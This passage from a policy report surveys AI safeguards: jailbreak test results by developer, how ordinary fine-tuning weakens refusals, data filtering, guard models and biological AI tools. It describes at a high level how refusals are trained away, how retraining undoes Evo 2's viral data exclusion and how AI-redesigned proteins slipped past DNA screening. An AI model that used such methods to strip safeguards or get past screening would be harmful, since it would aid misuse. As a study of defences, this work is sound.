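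Release type explains more of the difference between developers than money does. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Nvidia publishes the weights of its Nemotron models, while GPT-6.1 Terra runs only on OpenAI's service, so the gap between them in the contest may reflect this difference more than the companies' wealth. F5 found three of the four most capable open-weight models in the bottom third of its security ranking. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, for example, ranked fourth of 31 for capability and 24th for security. The exception, MiniMax-M3, ranked ninth for capability and tenth for security. It comes from a Chinese company that began as a start-up, so a fairly small developer can publish the weights of a strong model and still score better than most on security.

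Release type can't explain FAR.AI's results, however, because all four models were closed. Timm and colleagues attribute the success of the two models that held up to their developers' long investment in layered defences. Davies likewise attributes improvements to engineering work, and reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. The July 2026 *AI Safety Index* found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Google's result is harder to explain this way, since the company has long employed safety researchers. It may have spent a lot on safety in general but less, or later, on these defences.

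This explanation is hard to test because companies don't publish comparable figures for safety spending. It does correctly identify the two companies whose models withstood the attacks. But a random choice of two of the four companies would give the same pair one time in six, and Timm and colleagues offered the explanation after seeing the results.

Outside scrutiny may matter as well. A company with a famous chatbot can expect researchers, journalists and government testers to look for faults and publish them. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication, so they had the information they needed to make repairs and a reason to make them. Nvidia makes most of its money from chips, so a bad result for Nemotron probably hurts it less than a bad result for ChatGPT would hurt OpenAI. But scrutiny and spending tend to go together, so their effects are hard to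 separate, and xAI's safeguards did not reach the level of Anthropic's or OpenAI's despite plenty of publicity.

FAR.AI tested too few models to separate these explanations, and the companies that made them are all large. Anthropic may be small compared with Google, but it is far larger than a start-up of 40 people. Every company above a certain size may be able to afford good safeguards, so that differences depend on priorities, while smaller companies' safeguards may still depend on how much money they have. To find out, testers would have to include dozens of small developers, whose models rarely attract enough attention to be tested.

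The results are more immediately useful to a small deployer, which can get much stronger protection by choosing a different supplier, without hiring a safety specialist. It should check recent results for the exact model it plans to use, because the supplier's name is a poor guide to how well a model is protected and last summer's score may no longer apply.

### The leaders weaken their promises

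A good test result shows how a company's safeguards performed on one occasion, but the company can still change them or release a riskier model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July, examined what companies promise to do in such cases. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and found that even the four top-ranked companies had backed away from their pledges to pause.

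Anthropic ranked first overall with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute urged Anthropic to reverse the changes to its pause commitments. It found that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the internal group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it could not tell which body could stop a release without top executives' approval.

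Company size was a poor predictor of rank here too. Z.ai came fifth and the far larger Alibaba Cloud sixth, both ahead of xAI. Mistral, a much smaller company than Google or Meta, came last. The institute attributed the two Chinese companies' scores largely to Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that a good grade in the index doesn't mean a company's models withstand attacks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had the same overall grade, but their models performed very differently in FAR.AI's test that month. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the index, also campaigns for stricter control of AI and may judge a weakened promise more harshly than a neutral reviewer would.

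The companies defend the change by arguing that a company that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival while the dangerous technology arrives anyway. Some of the weakened pledges therefore depend on what competitors do. This protects a careful company from losing customers because of its caution, but a rival with poor safeguards can also give the others a reason not to stop.

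## Companies that adapt open-weight models: which safeguards survive

A small firm that rents a model can get stronger safeguards by switching suppliers. A firm that downloads a model and trains it further has less evidence about its safeguards, because published tests describe the original model and that training may have changed how the model handles dangerous requests.

Suppose an online pharmacy with 20 staff wants a chatbot that answers customers the way its pharmacists do. To keep health records off other companies' computers, it downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it on 5,000 past customer conversations and runs it on its own server. The pharmacy gets any safeguards the developer built into the weights, but none of those the developer runs around its own service. In the EU, a large enough change to a model can also give the company that made the change some of a developer's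 legal duties.

| Safeguard | Does it come with the weights? | After the pharmacy's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Yes | May weaken |
| Ignorance of topics filtered out of the training data | Yes | Remains, unless new data or a search tool supplies the missing facts |
| The developer's input and output filters | No, though some developers publish a guard model separately | The pharmacy has to add its own |
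| Account checks | No | The pharmacy decides who can use the chatbot |
| Monitoring for abuse | No | The pharmacy has to keep and read the logs |
| Published safety tests | Anyone can read them | They describe the original model |

Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals on purpose. The pharmacy's risk is that it weakens them by accident and doesn't notice.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

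Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data can weaken its safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained two models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions before and after the training and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The share of replies rated most harmful rose from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, so a firm can have the same problem when it adapts a closed model through the provider.

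Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded answers more likely. The pharmacy's conversations contain few refusals, if any. A change that improves answers about deliveries can also change how the model answers a request for poison.

Some harmless training examples seem to be riskier than others. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that damage to safeguards can come from harmless questions that the original model tended to refuse. For example, a parent might ask a pharmacist how many painkillers would be dangerous for a child, and the pharmacist would answer clearly so the parent knows when to call a doctor. A cautious model might refuse that question. Training on the pharmacist's reply teaches it to answer, and the change can spread to requests it should still refuse. If so, firms in medicine or security run a greater risk of weakening their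 model's safeguards than a firm that sells garden furniture.

A fine-tuned model can probably still recognise a harmful request. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal signals before and after fine-tuning. The signal for refusing was still present afterwards, but the signal for complying had become stronger. Copying the original model's final-layer signals into the fine-tuned model restored 97 percent of refusal's original lead over complying.

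The same researchers measured how quickly a model stops refusing harmful requests when it is trained further. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca examples, either changing all the weights or using LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. The table shows how many harmful requests the model then fulfilled and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

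| Training | Harmful requests fulfilled | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| All weights, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| All weights, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The training that produced the 75.4 percent figure also clearly damaged the model's knowledge. After 5,000 examples, the model scored little better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. The pharmacy would probably notice and start again with gentler settings. The model in the last row should worry the pharmacy more, because it has lost only three points of general knowledge and would seem to work well, yet it fulfils nearly half of the harmful requests.

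The pharmacy would most likely use LoRA too. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) examined about 50,000 models that people had adapted with lightweight methods of this kind and posted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. About 96 percent used LoRA.

### How common the damage is

Other experiments have found much less damage. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100 ordinary examples, its average harmfulness score went from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5. Guo and colleagues also saw no harm when they trained the standard model with LoRA on 100 examples. But they had given two other versions extra safety training until neither fulfilled any harmful requests. After training on the same 100 examples, one of these versions fulfilled 11 percent of harmful requests and the other 24.5 percent.

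Taraghi and colleagues trained four models on about 20,800 conversations per run, using four lightweight training methods with various settings. Across 235 usable results, the average safety score fell by 2.58 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. LoRA tended to preserve safety, while methods that train a hidden prompt did worse. Taraghi and colleagues used smaller LoRA add-ons and different training data than Guo and colleagues, and either difference might explain why their training did less harm despite using many more examples.

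The choice of model affected safety more than fine-tuning did on average. Before any fine-tuning, Meta's Llama-3-8B gave safe replies to 94 percent of the harmful requests and Mistral-7B to 55 percent, a gap 15 times as large as the average loss from fine-tuning. Google's Gemma was the only one of the four models with a significant average decline, while Qwen improved slightly. Guo and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on 5,000 examples with LoRA only slightly increased the share of harmful requests it fulfilled, from 7.3 to 9.1 percent.

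All these researchers did the training themselves, so their results don't show what happens when other people adapt models for their own purposes. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that others had published on Hugging Face. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored on average 4.9 points lower on safety than the instruct model. One of the eight was the base model, which Meta had not instruction-trained, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. The sample also includes models that their makers had deliberately made less safe. One version was 6.2 points safer than the original, and a smaller group of Qwen models showed no average loss. Han and Takahashi picked well-documented models, so the many releases with no description could be more or less safe than these.

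The studies suggest that light fine-tuning usually weakens safeguards modestly and occasionally weakens them a great deal. The pharmacy can't tell from averages which result it will get. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared 150 versions of two models and found that harmfulness scores could differ even when only the random starting point had changed. The pharmacy therefore has to test the exact version it will use, and again after each retraining.

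*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data also made models that process sound less likely to refuse harmful requests, although they could still detect them.

### Keeping or restoring refusals

The simplest remedy is to add harmful requests, paired with proper refusals, to the training data. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the Alpaca dataset, adding 250 of these safety examples reduced the share of replies rated most harmful from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. Adding 1,000 did no better, and the share stayed well above the 5.5 percent measured before fine-tuning.

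A short round of safety training afterwards may work better. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples reduced harmful compliance to zero in a model trained on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough for a model trained on 5,000. Writing 50 examples would take the pharmacy an afternoon. Most test scores stayed about the same after the safety training, though one reading score fell by more than ten points. The tests covered only knowledge and reading, so the pharmacy would also need to check whether the model had begun to refuse harmless questions.

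*RefusalGuard* (2026) changes the training method itself to protect the internal patterns that produce refusals while the model learns a new task. In its developers' tests, ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened models' refusals, while RefusalGuard preserved much more of them and kept maths scores competitive.

Han and Takahashi offer a patch that needs no training. They calculate the difference between how an original model processes harmful and harmless requests, then add it to the weights of any model descended from that original. On the Llama models, the patch raised safety scores by about 8.5 points, more than fine-tuning had lowered them, with little effect on harmless requests. On the Qwen models, safety gains came with more needless refusals and a greater loss of general ability. Han and Takahashi don't claim that the patch withstands determined attackers,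 and they warn that publishing it could help people who want to weaken refusals.

None of these methods needs much computing. They mainly need someone who knows that the problem exists and can apply a remedy and test the result. For testing, the pharmacy can use the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote, which have become a standard test. It should check the results for each category as well as the total, because the same study found that refusals about malware, fraud and economic harm were especially easy to weaken.

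### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to make sure a model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They tried to keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, which they measured with questions that are safe to answer, on subjects such as virology.

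The researchers first used software to search every document for listed terms, such as "pathogen". About 92 percent of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and passed without further checks. The researchers ran a small classifier on the rest and removed those it flagged as too closely related to the target. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and dropped every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 8.4 percent of the main training set.

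The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. On biothreat questions, they scored close to chance when they weren't shown a list of possible answers, but somewhat better on multiple-choice questions. They also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 further training steps on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much further training.

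Ordinary fine-tuning did not undo the filtering, which is the more relevant result for an adapter. After further training on Wikipedia text, the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that filtering had kept out. Circuit breaking, a rival method applied after training to scramble a model's processing of harmful material, quickly stopped working. Fifty safety examples may restore refusals, but the pharmacy's conversations are unlikely to contain the virology that a filtered model lacks.

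The filtered models could still answer the questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, as it would if the chatbot could search the web. Circuit breaking helped in that case, but none of the defences the researchers tried worked against further training combined with supplied documents. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who has found the right documents can read them without a model, so the model may add little.

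Filtering one field of biology out of the training data does nothing to prevent fraud or stop a chatbot from promising refunds that don't exist. Filtering suits knowledge that few honest users need. Programming is a harder case because, as Bengio and colleagues note, the coding skills customers pay for can also help attackers. The filtering study did not test a leading model or whether anyone could build a weapon.

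Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors, less than 1 percent of the computing that training required. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, that costs roughly $8,600, so a small developer that can afford to train a model of this size can also afford to filter its data. The pharmacy can't add this safeguard later, but it can choose a model whose developer says it filtered the training data.

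### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer about to publish a model's weights can't rely on refusals, so it needs to know what the model could do without them. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) describes such a test of gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, it trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to a web browser. For hacking, it trained the model to solve security puzzles as a coding agent.

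Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the "High" risk level in the company's safety framework. gpt-oss might have slightly increased the biological capabilities available from open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance them. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

This kind of test remains useful to an adapter after fine-tuning because it already assumes that someone has trained the refusals away. An ordinary refusal test describes only the model as it was before the pharmacy retrained it. Fine-tuning on a few thousand conversations about medicines is unlikely to make gpt-oss better at hacking than OpenAI's specialists could. But OpenAI's test covered only two dangers, and better training methods could since have raised the worst case. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in releasing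 the model it was testing.

OpenAI did not give the test's cost, but few smaller developers could have repeated it. They would need specialists to write and grade the biology tasks, engineers to build places for the model to practise, and enough computing power to train it repeatedly, all of which OpenAI already had. More developers could run a less demanding check like the one in the Deep Ignorance study, where each attempt to teach a model the filtered material took about 17 hours on two processors. That check measures knowledge on a public test and gives much weaker evidence of what a skilled attacker could get the model to do. A government institute or a shared laboratory could run the fuller test for several small developers.

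### Adding a guard model

The pharmacy can replace some of the developer's filters with a free guard model. Because the guard is separate, fine-tuning the chatbot doesn't weaken it.

When a customer writes a message, the pharmacy's software sends it to the guard first. The guard compares it with a set of forbidden categories and returns a label, such as "unsafe", or a score between 0 and 1. The software then passes the message to the chatbot, blocks it or refers it to a member of staff. The software can also use the guard to check the chatbot's answer before the customer sees it. If the guard returns a score, the pharmacy chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also more harmless ones.

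Many guards learn fixed categories during training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* describes two free guards that instead read a policy written by the developer, reason about whether a text violates it and show that reasoning. The pharmacy could write a rule that the chatbot must never tell a customer to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and change the rule later without retraining the guard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier and can tolerate slower answers. McKay's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI acknowledges classifiers trained on large data sets can still do better. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-made rules for products that teenagers use, for firms that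 don't want to write their own.

False alarms are a serious drawback. *Exstill* (2026), which compares public guards with its developers' own, found that gpt-oss-safeguard and two Qwen guards wrongly flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent of one set of harmless items. *Bielik Guard* (2026), also from developers of a competing guard, reports false-alarm rates of 16 to 17 percent for multilingual guards on real messages from Polish users. Both teams had a reason to choose tests on which their rivals did badly, but their figures are similar.

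Suppose the pharmacy receives 1,000 messages a day, ten of them harmful. Its guard catches nine of the ten but also flags 17 percent of the harmless messages, or 168 a day, so only about one flagged message in 20 is harmful. If the software blocks every flagged message, about one in six harmless messages gets no answer. If staff read them all, the chatbot saves much less work. A firm in this position may well raise the threshold for flagging or switch the guard off, and a count of firms that installed guards would not show that.

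Misses are harder to measure, because someone has to read the messages that the guard let through. The Bielik team had people check only texts that at least one guard had flagged, so it couldn't tell how many harmful texts every guard missed. The pharmacy couldn't estimate its guard's misses either, unless its staff regularly read a random sample of unflagged conversations.

A guard that works in English may do worse in the customer's language. In the *Exstill* tests, which used a score that combines misses and false alarms, Meta's Llama Guard 4 was 13 to 15 points behind a guard a third its size when tested in English, and further behind in other languages. The chatbot's own refusals can also vary by language. A testing exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) found that models' safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, and that protection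 against jailbreaks was the weakest. Averages can hide whether a guard is too strict or too lax in a particular language, so *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents another open guard, reports misses and false alarms separately for each language. *BabelSafe* (2026) measures both for 11 multilingual guards.

How well a guard works can depend even more on the subject of a prompt than on its language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested ShieldGemma-27B, a large guard model from Google, on prompts that asked for misinformation. The guard marked 6 percent of the English prompts unsafe, 2 percent of the Nepali ones and none of those in Igbo, a Nigerian language. One likely reason is that guards check for set categories of harm, which often don't include misinformation. A pharmacy that relied on such a guard to stop false claims about vaccines would have almost no protection against them.

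### Shared tools from ROOST

A guard only labels messages, so someone still has to act on the labels. ROOST, a non-profit that launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding, offers free software for this. Its founders include Google, OpenAI, Discord and the games company Roblox. ROOST's tool Coop lets staff review flagged material and decide what to do, and its tool Osprey searches streams of user activity for signs of abuse.

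ROOST also helps firms find free guard models. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, which ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls one of the core components of OpenAI's own safety system. Other models in its collection are small enough to run on modest computers. Mistral's Shieldstral has 3 billion parameters and checks text and images. Musubi's PolicyLM has 1.7 billion parameters and scores a message against several categories of a written policy at once.

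There is some evidence that organisations use these tools. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* reports that Osprey processes more than 50 million events a day at organisations such as the social network Bluesky. The chief executive of Kyodo, a messaging service with a small team, says in ROOST's *Coop 1.0* that Coop has transformed how the company protects children. Another adopter, with tens of millions of users, estimates that running Coop in-house cut its yearly spending on safety tools by about 95 percent.

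These reports come from ROOST and its satisfied users, and they cover activity and savings but not how much harm the tools caught or missed. Most of the adopters are also online platforms, which have moderators and engineers. Columbia SIPA's *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey* quotes the head of platform security at Notion, a software company that used Coop's predecessor. A pharmacy with 20 staff has no one in that role, so it would save the licence fee but still need someone to install the software, update it and read what it flags. Its cheapest option may be to let the chatbot answer only a short list of topics and send all other questions to a pharmacist.

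## University and start-up developers of biological AI models

Filtering the training data can keep a language model from learning virology, and a few developers have tried the same with biological AI models, which train on DNA, proteins and other biological data instead of text. Some of these models make predictions, such as how a protein will fold or whether a mutation will stop it from working. Others produce designs, such as a new protein that should stick to a virus and block it.

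*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* notes that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society. The worry is about the small remainder. For example, a model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape human immunity can help vaccine makers prepare, but it could also help someone make a more dangerous virus.

Universities make the vast majority of published biological AI models, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, though companies make more of the best-known ones. Most models are small enough for a university group to train, and about one in five is a fine-tuned version of an existing model.

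Most developers share their code, but fewer share the weights. Epoch AI found that 58 percent of models came with open code for running them, 46 percent with open training data and 23 percent with open weights. Only 3.8 percent were available just through an interface the developer controls. Keeping the weights private gives less protection when the code and data are public, because someone else can train the model again.

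### Counting the safeguards

The best-known figure, published in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that 3 percent of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. It comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models. In 2025, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, put the share at "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models, counting data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls as safeguards.

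Early in 2026 Epoch AI published a larger count, covering 1,196 models released since September 2024, and found documented safeguards for 3.2 percent of them. More than half of the models with safeguards were leading general-purpose language models such as GPT-5.2. Excluding these, the share is 1.4 percent. Epoch AI's percentages imply that this is about 17 models, of which 11 used safety techniques after training, six filtered their training data and one screened requests or outputs during use, so one model must have used two of these methods.

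The drop from 3 to 1.4 percent doesn't show that developers became less careful. The earlier database favoured leading models, which have safeguards more often, and the earlier count included risk evaluations, which Epoch AI now reports separately.

For the new count, Epoch AI used a language model to search each paper for concrete actions, such as leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data. Statements that the benefits outweigh the risks did not count. Staff checked every safeguard the language model found, but they fully reviewed only 72 of the 1,196 biological models, so they would have missed most of the safeguards it overlooked. The count would also leave out any safeguards that developers used but didn't describe. The true share of biological models with safeguards is therefore probably somewhat higher. Epoch AI did not test whether any of the safeguards work.

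A low share of models with safeguards is also less alarming than it sounds, because most biological models pose no substantial risk. A model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, for example, doesn't need a virus filter. The share of risky models that have safeguards would be a more useful measure.

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to identify which biological AI tools are risky. RAND Europe's *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes how the two groups found 1,131 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced to score. In the results, published in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, 13 tools were rated "Red", the level of highest concern, and another 15 "Amber", which calls for a case-by-case assessment.

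The *International AI Safety Report* adds that 61.5 percent of the tools with high misuse potential are fully open, which works out to 8 of the 13. With so few tools, reclassifying one would change the figure by about eight percentage points. The score also factors in availability, so some tools may have reached the top category partly because they are open. Because the two groups deliberately chose advanced tools, the 23 percent rated Red cannot be generalized to all biological models.

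Epoch AI releases the safeguard details of individual models only on request, to avoid helping people misuse them. Readers therefore can't easily check how many of the 13 Red tools have safeguards.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 is a well-documented attempt to make an open biological model safer. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with the chip maker NVIDIA and scientists from three universities. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced the release of its weights, code and training data. The developers trained Evo 2 on 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA and RNA, to predict the next letter, much as a language model predicts the next word. It can identify harmful mutations in human genes and propose new DNA sequences.

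Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants, out of the model's training data. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria and might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports that 16 of 285 bacteriophages designed with the model worked in the laboratory.

The exclusion weakened the model where its developers intended. Arc Institute found that Evo 2 did worse on human viruses and that its attempts at proteins from disease-causing viruses were "effectively random". *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, an outside study by Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), also found the model weak on human viruses. The average correlation between the model's predictions about mutations in these viruses and laboratory measurements was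 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

But anyone with the weights can train the model further, and the genomes left out of its training data are in public databases. Wei and colleagues found that further training restored some of the excluded knowledge, in some cases quickly, and that the model already contained some relevant information. The recovery was uneven, and the improved predictions were still weak. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, also found that further training could undo part of the exclusion. Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Jaspreet Pannu, who co-wrote that paper, had also worked on Evo 2.

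These tests were run on computers and don't show that anyone could use the retrained model to make a dangerous virus, but they do show that Arc overstated its claim in 2025 when it announced that the scientists had "ensured" the model would give no productive answers about these pathogens. The claim describes the model as Arc released it, but not every version that users can make from it.

The filtered language models that O'Brien and colleagues trained resisted much longer retraining. The difference may arise because living things share many genetic patterns, so a DNA model trained on everything except certain viruses may already have learned much of what applies to them. This explanation is speculative, and the two sets of tests measured different abilities.

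The exclusion also hinders legitimate research. Scientists working on influenza vaccines, or on viruses that attack cattle or wheat, get little help from Evo 2 as released. They can use another model or add the viruses back, but adding them back takes as much extra work for them as for someone with bad intentions. Most other uses are unaffected, including research on Alzheimer's disease and farm animal genetics. People had downloaded the Evo 2 models from Hugging Face more than 100,000 times by March 2026, though download counts don't measure how many virologists chose other models instead.

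EvolutionaryScale, a start-up, also filtered viral data out of the open version of its protein model, ESM3. A start-up that sells access has a commercial reason to keep its best model on its own computers, where it can also screen requests. A university group with nothing to sell would bear the expense of doing this without the commercial benefit.

### Why academic developers add so few safeguards

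A typical university model comes from a professor and a few students, none of whom works on security. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* that such developers are under pressure to publish quickly and have little capacity for safeguards or risk evaluations. They base this on expert judgement rather than a survey of developers. The Arc Institute, by contrast, had more than 2,000 high-end processors for several months, and a Stanford professor's research group helped it plan a responsible release.

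Grants can make the problem worse. If a group didn't budget for a safety evaluation when it applied, it may have no money for one by the time the model is ready. Running a controlled service is even harder, because someone has to pay for the computers and answer users after the grant has ended and the student who built the model has left.

Scientists also get credit for sharing their models and data. Other researchers cited the Evo 2 preprint more than 200 times in about a year and downloaded its training data more than 48,000 times. High citation and download counts help academics get jobs and grants. A model that nobody else can run will probably attract fewer citations, and other scientists will find it harder to check the results.

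Even developers with time and money have no agreed test for the risks of a biological model. A chatbot's developer can ask it a set of hazardous questions, but a protein model may only take in one sequence and return another. Biological models differ too much for one test to fit them all, and Hanke and colleagues add that some tests would need laboratory work with safe stand-in organisms. RAND plans a calculator that will estimate a model's risk from the features developers enter and suggest safeguards.

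Many developers may doubt that a narrow tool is dangerous, and they will often be right. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review from December 2024, found that much of the research on the danger was speculative or used immature methods, and that the available evidence did not show an immediate risk from existing tools. That conclusion may not hold for newer models, since the working bacteriophages came later. But those bacteriophages can't infect people, and anyone trying to misuse a design would still need the skill to make it in a laboratory.

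Nearly 200 leading protein designers signed a public statement acknowledging the risk and agreed to precautions. For individual papers, though, the authors often judge the risk themselves. One conference checklist asks whether a paper describes safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. *Purely Agent-Driven Black-Box Optimization for Biological Design* (2026) answered "N/A", meaning that the paper posed no such risk. *Leveraging generative hallucination and biophysics-informed modeling for unified biomolecular sequence-structure co-design* (2026) gave the same answer, on the grounds that it released no new pretrained model. Both answers may be correct, but a reader can't tell how much thought went into them.

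Excluding sensitive data from training takes few resources, yet developers did so for only about six of the biological models in Epoch AI's database. Many of the others had no dangerous data to exclude. For the rest, a better explanation than cost is probably that no rule or routine makes researchers consider exclusion before training.

Withholding a release also takes almost no effort at first. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) kept its code and data private for biosecurity reasons and offered access on request, subject to review. This slows down anyone who wants to check the work, and the researchers have to judge requests from strangers.

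### Managed access

Managed access would replace such case-by-case decisions with a system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, has drawn up a framework of risk levels for tools, tiers of access, and ways to verify that users are legitimate. NTI's *Safeguarding against global catastrophe* presents it as a way to reduce misuse while keeping the tools' benefits. For example, anyone might use a low-risk protein model, but only approved scientists could use a model that predicts changes in dangerous viruses.

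Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know your scientist*, propose that universities vouch for their researchers, much as banks verify their customers. They also propose screening the model's outputs and monitoring its users. They don't think filters are enough, because nobody can reliably predict what an unfamiliar biological sequence will do.

The checks would be harder for some scientists to pass than for others. A researcher at a famous university could get approval in an afternoon, while one at a small institute in a poorer country might have nobody the host trusts to vouch for them, even during a nearby outbreak. Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings warn in *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026) that restrictions meant to give defenders time could become private gatekeeping. They want developers to admit qualified institutions abroad, allow independent audits and publish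 their criteria for access.

Managed access also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. General-purpose AI may weaken managed access further, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. For instance, if the code and data for a restricted model are public, an AI agent could help someone without much training rebuild it.

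One answer is to restrict the most sensitive data instead of the models. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) describes a proposal called Biosecurity Data Levels, which would sort data into five levels with increasingly strict controls. Legitimate researchers would keep access to sensitive virus data, but nobody could download it anonymously. This would make data exclusions like Evo 2's harder to reverse, but mainly for new data, because copies of existing genomes are already stored around the world.

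### Conditions from funders and journals

Funders can act before a model exists, and many biological models have a known purpose from the start. Hanke and colleagues propose a review of risks and benefits whenever a planned model is likely to have a worrying capability or will train on sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers could recommend leaving some data out of training, restricting access to the model or, as a last resort, not building it. A group that receives these recommendations while applying for a grant can request money for the safeguards.

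Funders have so far made little use of this power. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, says its grant terms cover misuse risks, but it has published little about how they apply to AI. Several funders have signed an NTI compact promising biosecurity reviews before they award money, but the compact's guidance did not yet cover research done only on computers. A 2024 American policy recommended voluntary reviews of some computer models. President Trump ordered its replacement in May 2025, but the government had not released one when Hanke and colleagues were writing.

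The number of reviews could be manageable. Epoch AI's database drew on roughly 17 months of releases, or about 840 models a year. If one in 20 needed a review, there would be about 42 reviews a year worldwide. That share is an assumption, though, and a broad definition of "sensitive" could send hundreds of harmless projects to committees with no AI expertise.

Hanke and colleagues acknowledge other problems. Experts may disagree about what a model is likely to do. A professor who fears losing a grant may not flag a project, and a funder keen on a project may overrate its benefits. Slow reviews could push work to countries with weaker oversight, which would delay useful medicine without making anyone safer. Hanke and colleagues therefore suggest starting with voluntary reviews. Reviews would become compulsory only if trials showed that they work, and then only for the riskiest models.

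Journals can refuse a paper on a model that lacks safeguards, but the model has usually been released by then. *Nature* published the Evo 2 paper in March 2026, more than a year after Arc had made the model public. A journal can still ask authors to leave out dangerous details, and authors who expect this might change what they release beforehand.

### Screening DNA orders

Turning a design into a living organism usually requires ordering DNA. Many DNA manufacturers compare orders with known dangerous sequences and can refuse those that match. This check applies whichever model produced the design, and it requires nothing from a university group that shares a harmless protein model.

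Screening also has gaps. Researchers have shown that AI can redesign harmful proteins so that screening software fails to recognise them. Developers patched the software, and in laboratory tests the redesigned proteins were not active enough to be a threat. But later designs may work better, and buyers can look for a company that doesn't screen, so Trump and colleagues support a common worldwide standard.

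Few biosecurity researchers would rely on screening alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that no single layer of protection is enough for DNA and protein models. A RAND report from August 2026, described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), recommends nine measures, including protecting sensitive tools and data and making it harder to obtain the materials for a weapon. Model developers, such as university groups, can also help screeners by giving them a new design tool before its public release. The screeners can then find out which of the tool's designs their software misses and update the software in time.

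## The EU AI Act: lighter duties and support for smaller firms

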